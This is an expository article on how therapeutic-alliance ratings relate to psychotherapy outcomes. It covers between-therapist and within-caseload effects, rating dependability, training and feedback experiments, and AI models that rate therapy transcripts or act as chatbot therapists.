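Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007), in *Untangling the Alliance-Outcome Correlation*, estimated both associations in one model. They used records of 331 clients and 80 therapists at American university counseling centers. Clients completed the Working Alliance Inventory before session 4 and the OQ-45 at intake and at their last session. Leaving out the terms that adjust for intake scores, the model is

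$$y_{ij} = b_0 + b_W(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j) + b_B(\bar{x}_j-\bar{x}) + u_j + e_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the final score of client $i$ of therapist $j$, $x_{ij}$ is that client's alliance rating, $\bar{x}_j$ is the therapist's average rating and $\bar{x}$ is the average over everyone. The term $u_j$ covers other differences between therapists, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything else about the client.

The overall correlation, adjusted for intake scores, was a typical −.21. Nearly all of it came from differences between therapists. The between-therapist slope $b_B$ was −0.33 (95% CI −0.49 to −0.17), while the within-therapist slope $b_W$ was −0.08 (−0.18 to 0.02). Clients whose therapist's average rating was one standard deviation above the norm finished 5.8 points better on the 180-point OQ-45. Of two clients who gave the same rating, the one whose therapist had the higher average was likely to finish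 better.

Baldwin and colleagues suggest that clients' rating habits may explain why alliance ratings only weakly predict outcome among clients of the same therapist. A critical client will rate any therapist low but may benefit as much as anyone else. These habits partly cancel out when a therapist's ratings are averaged across clients.

They also used the gap between the slopes to test for reverse causation. They argue that if early improvement produced the ratings, clients who improved early would give higher ratings and have better outcomes within every caseload, so the two slopes should be about equal. But the slopes could differ even if every rating were a result of early improvement, because clients' rating habits add more noise to comparisons within a caseload than to comparisons between therapists' averages. They could not check for reverse causation directly because the records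 had no symptom scores between intake and the last session.

The 5.8 points are also probably an overestimate. Before alliance was added to the model, the estimated variance between therapists in final scores was 12.7, a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If average ratings reflect only lasting differences between therapists, the score differences they predict can't be larger than the actual score differences between therapists. The 3.6 is uncertain too, because the variance wasn't significantly above zero. The null result within caseloads is also uncertain, because Marcus, Kashy and Baldwin found a link both within caseloads and between therapists when they reanalyzed data from the same source with a different method in 2009.

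### Why the later studies seem to conflict

*Therapist-Level Moderation of Within- and Between-Therapist Process–Outcome Associations* (Coyne, Constantino and colleagues, 2021) lists eight earlier studies that separated the two levels. Three found a link at both levels, three only between therapists, and two only within caseloads. The paper's own data, from community clinics in Ohio, showed a link only between therapists. The Swedish study found one only within caseloads, as did *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* (van Benthem, Spijkerman and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study of people aged 13 to 23.

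| Study | Clients; therapists | Between therapists | Within caseloads | Favorable direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues | 331; 80 | −0.33 (−0.49 to −0.17) | −0.08 (−0.18 to 0.02) | Below 0 |
| *A relational perspective on the association between working alliance and treatment outcome* | 456; 50 | −0.54 (p ≈ .07) | −0.51 (p < .01) | Below 0 |
| Coyne and colleagues | 212; 42 | 0.62 (0.003 to 1.10) | 0.38 (−0.07 to 0.75) | Above 0 |
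| van Benthem and colleagues | 203; 61 | Odds ratio 0.98 (0.89 to 1.09) | Odds ratio 1.10 (1.04 to 1.16) | Above 1 |

The studies' results differ less than their conclusions. In Sweden the between-therapist and within-therapist coefficients were almost identical. The between-therapist one missed significance because there were only 50 therapists, so the result is poor evidence that therapists' averages don't matter. In Ohio the between-therapist interval barely excludes zero and the within-therapist interval barely includes it, but the two intervals mostly overlap.

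Of the four studies, only the Dutch one has a between-therapist estimate close to zero. Its clients rated the alliance right after the first session, when therapists had had little time to stand out, and differences between therapists accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in ratings. Therapists' average ratings therefore differed too little to have much chance of predicting outcomes.

A between-therapist link therefore probably exists in adult therapy, but its size is uncertain. The within-therapist link may also vary by therapist. Coyne and colleagues estimated that when a therapist's link was 1.5 standard deviations below the norm, clients who gave higher ratings did worse than that therapist's other clients.

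Therapists' own alliance ratings are an even worse basis for comparing therapists. In Sweden and the Netherlands, about 45% of the variance in these ratings reflected how favorably each therapist rated clients in general. In the Dutch study, therapists who thought they formed strong alliances got no better ratings from their clients than other therapists ($r = -.01$).

### The indirect evidence from meta-analyses

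Most published studies report only the overall correlation between alliance and outcome, so a meta-analysis can't separate differences between therapists from differences between clients of the same therapist. In *Therapist effects in the therapeutic alliance–outcome relationship*, Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) instead used an indirect index, the number of clients in a study divided by the number of therapists. They reasoned that when each therapist has few clients, more of the variation in ratings lies between therapists, so those studies should report higher correlations if therapists are the source of the link. The ratio was significantly related to the correlation, and they concluded that differences between therapists matter more than differences between clients.

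Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, repeated the analysis with 152 studies and 827 correlations. The ratio was still significant after adjustment for the questionnaire, the study design, personality disorders, and who rated the alliance and the outcome.

These results are weaker evidence about therapists than the sample size suggests, because the ratio should hardly affect the correlation. In a study with $N$ clients and $n$ clients per therapist, the fraction of the between-therapist variance that remains in the data is

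$$\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

With 100 clients, raising the number of clients per therapist from one to ten lowers this fraction only from 1 to .91. If therapists account for the same shares of variance as in Sweden and in Wampold and Brown's data, differences between them contribute at most .06 to the overall correlation, so this drop would change the correlation by about .005. Either therapists differ far more in most studies than those shares suggest, or the studies with few clients per therapist also differ in some other way that the analysis didn't adjust for.

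### How many ratings a therapist needs

*Dependability* is the share of the variance in an average rating that reflects lasting differences rather than which sessions or clients happened to be included. Crits-Christoph and colleagues (2011) estimated it from alliance ratings that 45 depressed clients of nine therapists made at every session, and checked the results in two other samples. A single rating was only marginally acceptable for comparing clients, and at least four were needed to raise dependability above .90. They concluded that comparing therapists requires ratings from about 60 clients per therapist.

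Crits-Christoph and colleagues also found that the alliance at session 3 explained 4.7% of the variance in outcome, while the average over sessions 3 to 9 explained 14.7%. Less noise can account for only part of that rise. If the average of four ratings has a dependability of .90, a single rating has about .69 and the average of seven has about .94, which would raise 4.7% to roughly 6.4%. The rest may be due to chance in a small sample or to reverse causation. They found signs of reverse causation in later sessions and recommended averaging only early ratings.

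The figure of 60 clients isn't a constant. Baldwin, Imel and Atkins (2012) published a comment on how it depends on the variance between therapists. If $p_x$ is again the therapists' share of the variance in ratings, the dependability of an average over $n$ clients is

$$D = \frac{n\,p_x}{1+(n-1)\,p_x}$$

A therapist's average rating needs 16 clients to reach a dependability of .80 if therapists account for 20% of the variance in ratings, about 52 if they account for the Swedish 7.1%, and nearly 500 if they account for the Dutch 0.8%. The therapists in Baldwin and colleagues' 2007 study had an average of 4.1 clients each. At the Swedish percentage, their average ratings would have a dependability of .24, so about three quarters of the variance between those averages would come from which clients each therapist happened to see.

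Collecting more ratings from the same clients doesn't help much. Suppose 7% of the variance in ratings comes from differences between therapists, 62% from lasting differences between their clients and 31% from fluctuation between sessions. With 40 forms, four ratings from each of 10 clients give a dependability of .50, while one rating from each of 40 clients gives .75.

### When caseloads differ

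Even a reliable average may reflect the clients more than the therapist. The counseling centers in the 2007 study assigned clients by their usual procedures, and the analysis could adjust only for intake scores. Two clients with the same OQ-45 score may differ in motivation, diagnosis or support at home, and a therapist known for handling difficult cases may get more clients who tend to improve less and give lower ratings. Therapists also worked at different centers. If one center had shorter waits or a better-off student body, all its therapists could have had higher ratings and better outcomes for that reason.

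Clients who leave early can also distort the comparison. The 2007 study included only clients who came to at least four sessions, so a therapist whose unhappy clients quit after two would have looked better than one who persuaded such clients to stay. In the Ohio clinics, 21% of clients stopped before session 3.

The Ohio data came from a trial that randomized how clinics chose a therapist for each client, not which therapist the client saw. Clients matched to therapists using measurement data improved much more than clients assigned as usual ($d = 0.75$). Results therefore depend heavily on which therapist sees which client, so a therapist's average will depend on which clients they see.

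Random assignment to therapists would make caseloads comparable on average, though caseloads of five would still differ a lot by chance. It wouldn't show that the alliance makes some therapists better, since therapists who form good alliances may also be better in other ways. Someone choosing a therapist doesn't need to know whether the alliance is the cause, as long as the therapist's average predicts how new clients will do.

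The benefit to a manager of choosing therapists by their ratings depends on how many clients each average covers. Coyne and colleagues estimated that, compared with other therapists, a therapist one standard deviation higher on average alliance had outcomes .54 standard deviations better. Suppose that is right and therapists differ by 1.3 PHQ-9 points, as above. Choosing a therapist whose average rating is one standard deviation above the norm would then improve each client's outcome by about 0.4 points if the average covers five clients, and 0.7 points if it covers 60. If the between-therapist correlation is negative, as in Ruth, Sam and Tessa's clinic, the same choice would make clients worse off.

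Anyone who uses ratings to choose between helpers, whether therapists or AI models, needs to know how strongly helpers' average ratings are associated with their average outcomes, measured over many comparable clients per helper. Even a large correlation between ratings and outcomes across individual clients can't replace that information.

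## Experiments that raise the alliance or act on ratings

Most of the evidence on the alliance so far is observational. An experiment changes something for a randomly chosen group of clients, so other factors, such as hopefulness, are about equal between groups. Experiments show that a practitioner's manner can change how patients say they feel. It is less certain that training therapists to build better alliances improves clients' outcomes, and showing therapists their clients' ratings seems to help only slightly.

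Nobody can assign an alliance at random, because client and therapist have to build it themselves. Researchers can only assign something that tends to improve it, such as a therapist with extra training, and the training may help clients in other ways too. The total effect of the training on outcome is

$$\tau = ab + c$$

where $a$ is how much the training raises the alliance, $b$ is how much a better alliance improves the outcome, and $c$ is the benefit by every other route, such as better technique. A trial measures $\tau$, and it also measures $a$ if clients rate the alliance. If $c$ were zero, $b$ would simply be $\tau/a$. If the training also improves technique, $\tau/a$ is too high.

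### A warm practitioner and a silent one

One of the clearest experiments on the therapeutic relationship comes from medicine. In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) studied 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic disorder that causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowel function. A third stayed on a waiting list. The rest received sham acupuncture twice a week, with needles that retract into the handle instead of piercing the skin.

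The two acupuncture groups differed in how the practitioner behaved. In the "limited" group, the first conversation lasted less than five minutes, and practitioners told patients they had instructions not to converse. In the "augmented" group, it lasted 45 minutes. Practitioners asked about the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and understanding of the illness, listened actively, expressed empathy, and said they had had good results with this condition. They could not add anything with a known benefit, such as relaxation exercises.

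| After three weeks | Waiting list | Limited | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients reporting adequate relief | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall improvement (1 to 7; 4 is no change) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Fall in symptom severity (0 to 500) | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Gain in quality of life (0 to 100) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

The augmented group did significantly better than the limited group on all four measures, by about half a standard deviation on overall improvement and symptom severity. Results were similar at six weeks. The same four acupuncturists treated both groups, so better practitioners can't explain the difference.

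It's harder to say how much of the difference came from the alliance. None of the four outcome measures was an alliance rating, so the size of $a$ is unknown. The augmented patients also got more of the practitioner's time and a more confident promise of relief. *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* points out that the practitioners' script conveyed competence as well as warmth. Patients' faith in the treatment may also have mattered, since by six weeks 84% of the augmented group thought the acupuncture was genuine, compared with 56% of the limited group.

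Kaptchuk and colleagues relied only on patients' own reports, because irritable bowel syndrome has no objective measure of severity. Nurses who didn't know which group a patient was in collected the answers. This should have made patients less likely to adjust their answers out of politeness to the practitioner, but those who felt well cared for may still have rated the same pain as milder. The comparison was also extreme, since few clinicians refuse to talk to their patients. A clinic that turned a decent relationship into a very good one would probably gain less.

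### Training therapists to build the alliance

Psychotherapy researchers have mostly tried to change the alliance by training therapists. *Can Therapists Be Trained to Improve Their Alliances?* (Crits-Christoph and colleagues, 2006) was an early pilot in which a few therapists treated depressed clients before, during and after training in alliance-fostering techniques. Alliance ratings rose by a moderate to large amount, but the sample was too small for the rise to be statistically significant. After the training, depression improved only slightly more, and quality of life somewhat more. The pilot had no comparison group of untrained therapists, so the rise in alliance ratings could also reflect practice.

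A later approach, alliance-focused training, teaches therapists to notice and repair ruptures. Schenk, Fürer and colleagues (2020), in *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders*, give an example from a session with a 16-year-old who keeps answering "I do not know". The therapist eventually remarks that the two of them seem stuck and asks whether all the questions feel like pressure.

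Schenk and colleagues also describe a trial of this training by Muran and colleagues (2018). Clients with anxious or avoidant types of personality disorder had 30 sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy, and their therapists began the training after either session 8 or session 16. Staggering the start separates the effect of training from the ordinary course of therapy. A change caused by training should come about eight sessions later in the second group, whereas clients who open up simply with time should do so at about the same session in both groups.

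After the training began, therapists blamed and directed clients less and affirmed them more. Clients expressed themselves more and deferred to the therapist less. These results come from a system for coding how two people behave towards each other, so they are better evidence of a real change in the sessions than a higher alliance rating would be. The evidence on outcome is much weaker. Clients who expressed themselves more had better outcomes, but this is again a correlation. Every therapist had started the training by session 16, so the trial had no untrained group at the end and could only compare clients who had 22 sessions after the training began with clients who had 14.

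The wider evidence on ruptures has the same gap. Schenk and colleagues cite a synthesis by Eubanks and colleagues in which repairing ruptures correlated .29 with outcome over 11 studies with 1,314 clients. But *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* notes that the same synthesis found no significant effect of training therapists to repair them. Over six studies, the correlation between training and outcome was .11 (95% CI −.09 to .30), which is compatible with no benefit and also with one as large as the .29 suggests. A third factor may contribute to the .29 correlation too, since clients who are easier to help may also be easier to reconcile with.

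The newest synthesis, *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025), pooled 13 controlled studies of supervision, in which a senior colleague regularly discusses a therapist's cases with them. With supervision, the alliance averaged 0.52 standard deviations higher and symptoms 0.24 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results depended heavily on the comparison group.

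| Effect of supervision, in standard deviations | Compared with no supervision | Compared with another active condition |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 1.12 higher | 0.05 higher |
| Therapists' competence | 0.95 higher | 0.12 higher |
| Clients' symptoms | 0.28 lower | 0.11 lower |

Only the effects on alliance and competence in the first column were significant. If we put the figures from that column into the earlier formula and assume that supervision works only through the alliance, we get

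$$b = \frac{\tau}{a} = \frac{0.28}{1.12} = 0.25$$

So raising the alliance by one standard deviation would reduce symptoms by a quarter of a standard deviation. This is close to what the pooled correlation of .278 would imply if it were entirely causal. But the same supervision raised therapists' competence nearly as much as the alliance, so $c$ is probably not zero. If half the reduction in symptoms came from greater competence, $b$ would be only about 0.13. The calculation is rough because the alliance and symptom figures come from partly different studies, and Schreyer and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

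*Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach*, a protocol from July 2025, describes a randomized trial of alliance training at several centers with depressed clients. The trial should give a better estimate of $\tau$, which is all a clinic needs to decide whether to pay for the training. Estimating $b$ is harder. It would help to compare alliance training with equally intensive training in something else, such as cognitive therapy techniques, and to check that only the alliance training raises the alliance.

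### Using a randomized trial to estimate the effect of the alliance

The $\tau/a$ calculation is a simple case of the *instrumental variables* method. An instrument is a variable that affects the suspected cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and is unrelated to hidden third factors. Random assignment to training meets the last condition by design, but it meets the second only if training affects the outcome in no other way.

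Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, applied a more elaborate version to a trial of 308 people in a first or second acute episode of psychosis. Participants received cognitive behavioral therapy, supportive counseling, or only routine care, which mostly meant hospital treatment and antipsychotic medication. After 18 months, psychiatrists who didn't know which treatment each participant had received rated the participants' symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which runs from 30 to 210. Therapy clients scored 6.2 points lower than people in routine care, with similar results for the two therapies.

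Goldsmith and colleagues asked whether sessions help more when the alliance is good. Simply comparing clients with better and worse alliances wouldn't answer this, because other factors may affect both the alliance and the outcome. *Dose–response modeling in mental health using stein‐like estimators with instrumental variables*, which reanalyzes the same trial, explains that the number of sessions has a similar problem, because people choose how often to attend and their reasons may be related to how ill they are.

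In the model, therapy changes client $i$'s symptom score by

$$\beta_S S_i + \beta_{SA} S_i A_i$$

where $S_i$ is the number of sessions attended and $A_i$ is the client's alliance rating at session 4. The effect of one session at an alliance of zero is $\beta_S$, and $\beta_{SA}$ is how much that effect changes with each additional point of alliance. The alliance has no term of its own because it can't do anything without sessions.

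A single comparison between therapy and routine care isn't enough to estimate the two unknowns. Goldsmith and colleagues got further comparisons by letting the effect of being offered therapy vary with treatment center, the client's education, initial symptom severity, and how long the psychosis had gone untreated.

An invented example with two centers shows how this works. Suppose clients attend eight sessions at both, but the average alliance is 6 at the first center and 5 at the second. Suppose also that therapy lowers the average symptom score by 12 points at the first center and 2 at the second, each compared with routine care at the same center. Then

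$$8\beta_S + 48\beta_{SA} = -12$$
$$8\beta_S + 40\beta_{SA} = -2$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $\beta_{SA} = -1.25$, so $\beta_S = 6$. Each session lowers the score by 2.75 points at the best possible alliance of 7 and raises it by 6 at an alliance of zero. The method is attractive because it doesn't require comparing clients who formed good alliances with clients who formed bad ones. But the conclusion that therapy with a bad alliance does harm came from two centers where therapy helped on average.

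The real estimates are similar. Each session lowered symptoms by 2.91 points at an alliance of 7 (95% CI 0.90 to 4.91) and raised them by 7.74 points at an alliance of 0 (1.03 to 14.45). On a straight line between these two estimates, sessions have no effect at an alliance of about 5.1. Goldsmith and colleagues conclude that the alliance has a causal effect on outcome, and that therapists should not persist with therapy for psychosis if the alliance is poor.

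That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- **No other reason for the effect to vary.** In the example, the first center could have had therapists with better technique. The method would then credit the alliance with the benefit of the technique. People whose psychosis had gone untreated for longer might also benefit less from therapy for reasons unrelated to the alliance. Randomization makes the therapy and routine care groups comparable at each center, but it does nothing to make the centers comparable with each other.
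- **Strong enough instruments.** If centers, education and the other variables barely predict attendance and alliance, the estimates become unstable and drift back towards the ordinary correlation.
- **A straight line all the way down.** Goldsmith and colleagues treat the alliance questionnaire, the CALPAS, as running from 0 to 7, although its items usually start at 1. Few clients rate any alliance near the bottom, so the estimate at zero is an extrapolation. Taken literally, it means that eight sessions would add 62 points, ten times the average benefit of therapy in this trial.
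- **Missing ratings that the other data can predict.** Among clients offered therapy, 45% had no alliance score. The model fills the gap on the assumption that missing scores can be predicted from what is known about each client. That would fail if some clients left early or didn't fill in the form because they disliked the therapist.

The first assumption is probably the weakest. The trial also did not randomize which therapist a client saw, so the analysis had to attribute all variation in the alliance to clients. The trial's main strengths are that someone other than the client scored the outcome and did so long after the alliance rating, so neither shared-rater bias nor a passing good mood can explain the result. The result is some evidence that the alliance matters in early psychosis, but far from proof that a weak alliance makes therapy harmful.

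### Showing clients' ratings to therapists

Other experiments give therapists information rather than changing their training. In *progress feedback*, clients regularly complete a standard questionnaire during treatment and the therapist sees the results. Therapists may need this because they are bad at spotting clients who are getting worse. Lambert and Shimokawa (2011), in *Collecting Client Feedback*, cite a study in which therapists predicted failure for only 3 of the 550 clients they rated, although they knew that about 8% of clients at their clinic deteriorated, which would be 44 of the 550.

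The two most common feedback systems use alliance ratings differently. The Outcome Questionnaire (OQ) system mainly tracks symptoms and functioning. It compares each client's OQ-45 scores with the recovery expected for someone who started at the same level, and warns the therapist if the client is *not on track*. In some versions, the client then answers 40 more questions, the first 11 of which are about the relationship with the therapist. A decision tree, the *clinical support tool*, guides the therapist through possible problems with the alliance, motivation, social support, diagnosis and medication.

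In the Partners for Change Outcome Management System, every client rates how they are doing on the four-item Outcome Rating Scale and rates the alliance on the Session Rating Scale. Clients normally complete the scales in front of the therapist, and the two discuss the answers.

Early on, Lambert and Shimokawa reported a correlation of .23 ($d = 0.47$) between Partners for Change feedback and outcome, and one of .33 ($d = 0.70$) for support tools among clients who were not on track. They wrote that feedback could halve the number of clients who deteriorate. More recent estimates are smaller. In *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, de Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021) pooled 58 studies with 21,699 clients and found an average effect on symptoms of $d = 0.15$. At that effect size, a randomly chosen client whose therapist received feedback would do better than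 one whose therapist didn't about 54% of the time.

| Type of feedback | All clients: $d$ (95% CI) | Clients not on track: $d$ (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.20) | 0.17 (0.09 to 0.25) |
| Partners for Change | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.32) | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.23) |
| OQ system | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.36) |
| Scores only, any system | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.18) | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25) |
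| Scores with expected recovery | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.28) | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) |
| Expected recovery and support tools | 0.16 (0.02 to 0.30) | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.50) |

Feedback also reduced dropout from 24.5% to 20.9%. The share of clients who deteriorated fell from 5.4% to 4.6%, but the difference was not significant.

For clients who are not on track, whom a clinic most needs to help, showing therapists the scores alone had almost no effect, whereas adding support tools had a moderate effect (0.36). This makes sense if knowing that a client is doing badly is less useful than knowing what to try next. However, the 0.36 comes from only six studies, some of which used clients the clinic had treated earlier as the comparison group, without random assignment. The support tools also cover much more than the alliance, so the result can't show that the relationship questions caused the improvement.

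Partners for Change shows the opposite pattern, with a clear effect across all clients and little effect for those not on track. The alliance rating may not explain the overall effect, because the system differs from its rival in several other ways. Its questionnaires are shorter, and client and therapist discuss them together immediately. To isolate the rating's effect, a trial would have to randomly give some therapists only the symptom scores and others the alliance ratings as well.

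A feedback trial can also fail because therapists don't look at the feedback. de Jong and colleagues cite a Dutch trial in which only half the therapists used the reports, and only their clients benefited. In *Effects of Routine Feedback to Clinicians on Mental Health Outcomes of Youths* (2011), a trial with 340 young people at 28 American sites, a third of the clinicians who could get weekly feedback never viewed any. Young people at the feedback sites still improved faster, by 0.18 standard deviations on their own ratings, 0.24 on clinicians' and 0.27 on caregivers'. The effect on clinicians' ratings rose to 0.40 when the analysis took into account how many reports they had viewed. But the trial randomized sites rather than the viewing of reports, so the clinicians who read every report may have been better clinicians to begin with.

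The researchers had planned to test online training in the alliance and related skills in the same trial, but they dropped that part because only a third of the clinicians opened the training modules before seeing their first client.

The choice of outcome measure also affects the results. De Jong and colleagues found an average effect of 0.19 in studies that used the feedback questionnaire itself as the outcome measure. In studies with an independent measure, the effect was 0.08, and the confidence interval just included zero. Some studies of Partners for Change allow a closer comparison because they used several outcome measures. Within those studies, the effect was 0.35 on the system's own Outcome Rating Scale and 0.15 on other questionnaires.

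The Outcome Rating Scale may be more sensitive to change. But clients often complete it in front of a therapist who will discuss the answers with them, and some may give better scores to avoid disappointing the therapist. If so, more than half of the apparent benefit came from measuring the outcome with a scale that was also part of the treatment.

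## Ratings by AI judges and ratings of AI support

Clients find it tiresome to rate every session, and many forms come back late or not at all. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can instead estimate the rating from the session transcript. Ratings from the best of these AI judges agree moderately with clients' own alliance ratings, but that agreement is very little evidence of whether the AI ratings predict recovery. Clients now also rate AI helpers, often about as highly as human therapists. The few studies that relate these ratings to symptoms found links of different strengths, and the links were weak in the studies that collected alliance ratings before measuring the outcome.

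### How researchers build and check an AI judge

In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an AI judge from 793 text-based counseling sessions with 82 clients of a Chinese online service. After each session, the client completed the 12-item short form of the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), scoring each item from 1 to 5. The scores don't show why clients chose them, so GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, drafted a reason for each of the 9,516 item scores based on the transcript and the score, and one of two counseling experts corrected it. The reason given for one low score was that the counselor had let the client talk without suggesting anything to do.

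Li and colleagues then trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read a transcript and produce the item scores and the reasons for them. They tested it on clients whose sessions were not in its training data and judged its scores against the clients' own ratings.

| Who or what rated the session | Goals: correlation with client's rating | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session's counselor | .30 | .30 | .22 |
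| Llama 3.1 8B without extra training | .24 | .36 | .26 |
| GPT-4o without extra training | .43 | .48 | .37 |
| CARE, trained on scores only | .45 | .45 | .44 |
| CARE, trained on scores and reasons | .52 | .50 | .46 |

CARE's ratings were closer to the clients' ratings than the counselors' were, but the comparison is a little unfair. The counselors filled in their own version of the questionnaire, so they were rating the alliance as they saw it, not guessing the client's answers. Li and colleagues also picked the version of each trained model with the highest correlation on the same clients they used for the final test, which probably makes CARE's figures slightly too high.

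CARE is better at ranking sessions than at predicting their actual ratings. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual rating) was 1.00 for goals. Predicting the average rating for every session would have given an error of about 1.04, the variance of the ratings. GPT-4o's error was 2.03, although it ranked sessions fairly well. If CARE predicts a rating of 3.5, a clinic therefore can't assume that the client would have answered 3.5.

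The correlations also mix differences between clients with changes from session to session. CARE could reach a correlation of .5 by identifying which clients are generally content, without detecting when one client's alliance weakens. Two of its errors suggest this risk is real. One client arrived late and left early but wrote politely, and CARE inferred a high level of respect. Another praised earlier sessions and then barely responded, and CARE gave too much weight to the praise.

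Li and colleagues then scored 2,236 more sessions and compared individual counselors, one of whom was rated below average on all three parts of the alliance. Comparing counselors needs its own check, because a judge that ranks sessions fairly well may still rank counselors badly. Similarly, a correlation across clients doesn't show which therapists get better results.

Some AI judges need no training on ratings. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) used existing models with written instructions to rate about 2,000 hours of therapy transcripts from 37 clients. The prompt for rapport included four items from the bond part of the WAI's observer version. It required the model to give reasons before choosing a rating from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged three runs. Other prompts covered the therapist's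 empathy and the client's self-disclosure and emotions.

The models were compared with observers, who were trained students, mostly without clinical experience, rating samples of the transcripts. Agreement ranged from .60 to .81. The highest figure, for rapport, is an intraclass correlation for averaged ratings, which tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation. The ordinary correlation between the model's rapport scores and the students' was .68. Putting two sets of scores and a correlation of .68 into the earlier formula for alpha gives .81, which is probably where the higher figure comes from. The students' own agreement on rapport was .72, but this also describes an average, over six raters. By the same kind of calculation, two individual students would correlate at only about .30. The model therefore reproduces the students' consensus fairly well, but how well it matches the clients'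 experience is unknown. Chen and colleagues point out that clients' and observers' views of the alliance are not strongly related.

Chen and colleagues had no later symptom scores, but they tested whether rapport in one session predicted how much the client disclosed in the next. They found essentially no association (−.003). Therapist empathy predicted slightly more disclosure in the client's next turn (.086), but the same model scored both, so shared-rater bias may have inflated this association. That bias is less of a concern for the association between empathy and expressions of sadness and anxiety (.118), because a different model scored the emotions.

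Baihan Lin and colleagues published another method, COMPASS, in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, it converts each remark and each questionnaire item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and estimates the alliance from how close the two lists are. This calculation doesn't require a client's rating, an observer's rating or a later outcome, so the scores can't be assumed accurate until someone compares them with one of these. Li and colleagues also object that the method treats each remark separately and so misses the course of the conversation.

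Interviewers can sometimes predict a patient's ratings better than an AI model can. In *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis*, Shi, Balazia and colleagues (2026) studied 106 conversations between research assistants and patients with depression. Patients rated whether they felt better, whether the conversation had helped and how easy it was to share personal information. The interviewers' guesses correlated .37 with these ratings, compared with .29 for the best text-only model. Averaging an interviewer's guess with a model's prediction raised the correlation to .40. The standard was again the client's own rating, but of a single conversation rather than an alliance in therapy.

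### Why agreement doesn't carry over to outcomes

Suppose an AI judge's scores correlate .6 with clients' alliance ratings, and those ratings correlate .28 with outcome. The judge's scores then share 36% of their variance with the clients' ratings. If the other 64% is unrelated to outcome, the judge's scores will correlate .17 with outcome (.6 × .28). But that 64% could be positively or negatively related to outcome, which would make the correlation higher or lower.

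If $J$ is the judge's score, $A$ the client's alliance rating and $O$ the outcome, the earlier formula for adjusting a correlation for a third factor can be rearranged to give

$$r_{JO} = r_{JA}\,r_{AO} + r_{JO\cdot A}\sqrt{(1-r_{JA}^2)(1-r_{AO}^2)}$$

Here $r_{JO\cdot A}$ is the correlation between judge and outcome after adjustment for the client's rating. It can be anything from −1 to 1, so with these numbers

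$$r_{JO} = .168 \pm .768$$

The correlation between the judge's score and outcome can be anywhere from −.60 to .94. It is .17 only if the score adds no information about outcome beyond the client's rating.

| Judge's correlation with client's rating | Lowest possible correlation with outcome | If the judge adds no information | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | −.83 | .08 | 1.00 |
| .50 | −.69 | .14 | .97 |
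| .60 | −.60 | .17 | .94 |
| .90 | −.17 | .25 | .67 |
| .96 | .00 | .27 | .54 |

Real judges are unlikely to be near either end of the range. If the adjusted correlation is between −.2 and .2, the judge's correlation with outcome is between .01 and .32. Even in this narrower range, a judge's score could be useless or could predict outcome better than the client's own rating.

An AI judge's ratings of therapy transcripts could predict outcome better or worse than alliance ratings do. A judge that gives higher ratings when clients mention progress, such as sleeping well all week, may predict outcome better, although it would be measuring improvement and not the alliance. If it gives higher ratings for politeness, it could do worse, since some clients stay polite while they give up on the therapy.

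Better agreement with clients' ratings can't by itself show that an AI judge's scores predict outcome. To guarantee even a positive correlation with outcome, the scores would have to correlate above .96 with clients' ratings. But a questionnaire with a reliability of .87, the top of the range for the leading alliance measures, shouldn't correlate above about $\sqrt{.87} = .93$ with any other score. No realistic judge can reach .96, so the only way to find out is to compare its scores with outcomes. None of the checks on CARE, on Chen and colleagues' models or on Shi and colleagues' models did this.

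### When clients rate a chatbot

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, is the best-known AI helper with both alliance and symptom data. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes the trial, in which 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder received the chatbot and 104 joined a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and by 2.63 points in the waiting-list group.

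The effect of the chatbot is therefore about 3.5 points. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% in people with depression, but that figure includes improvement that would have happened anyway. The comparison with a waiting list also can't separate the benefit of the conversation from the benefit of having any treatment at all.

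C4TBH's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from a Dartmouth research center, reports that users rated their alliance with Therabot 3.59 out of 5 on average (SD = 1.27) and their satisfaction 5.30 out of 7. The researchers described the alliance as comparable to that in outpatient psychotherapy, but they did not randomly assign anyone to a human therapist. A high average alliance and a large average improvement don't show that the users with the best alliances improved most. The alliance ratings varied a lot, so Therabot's users would be a good group in which to test this.

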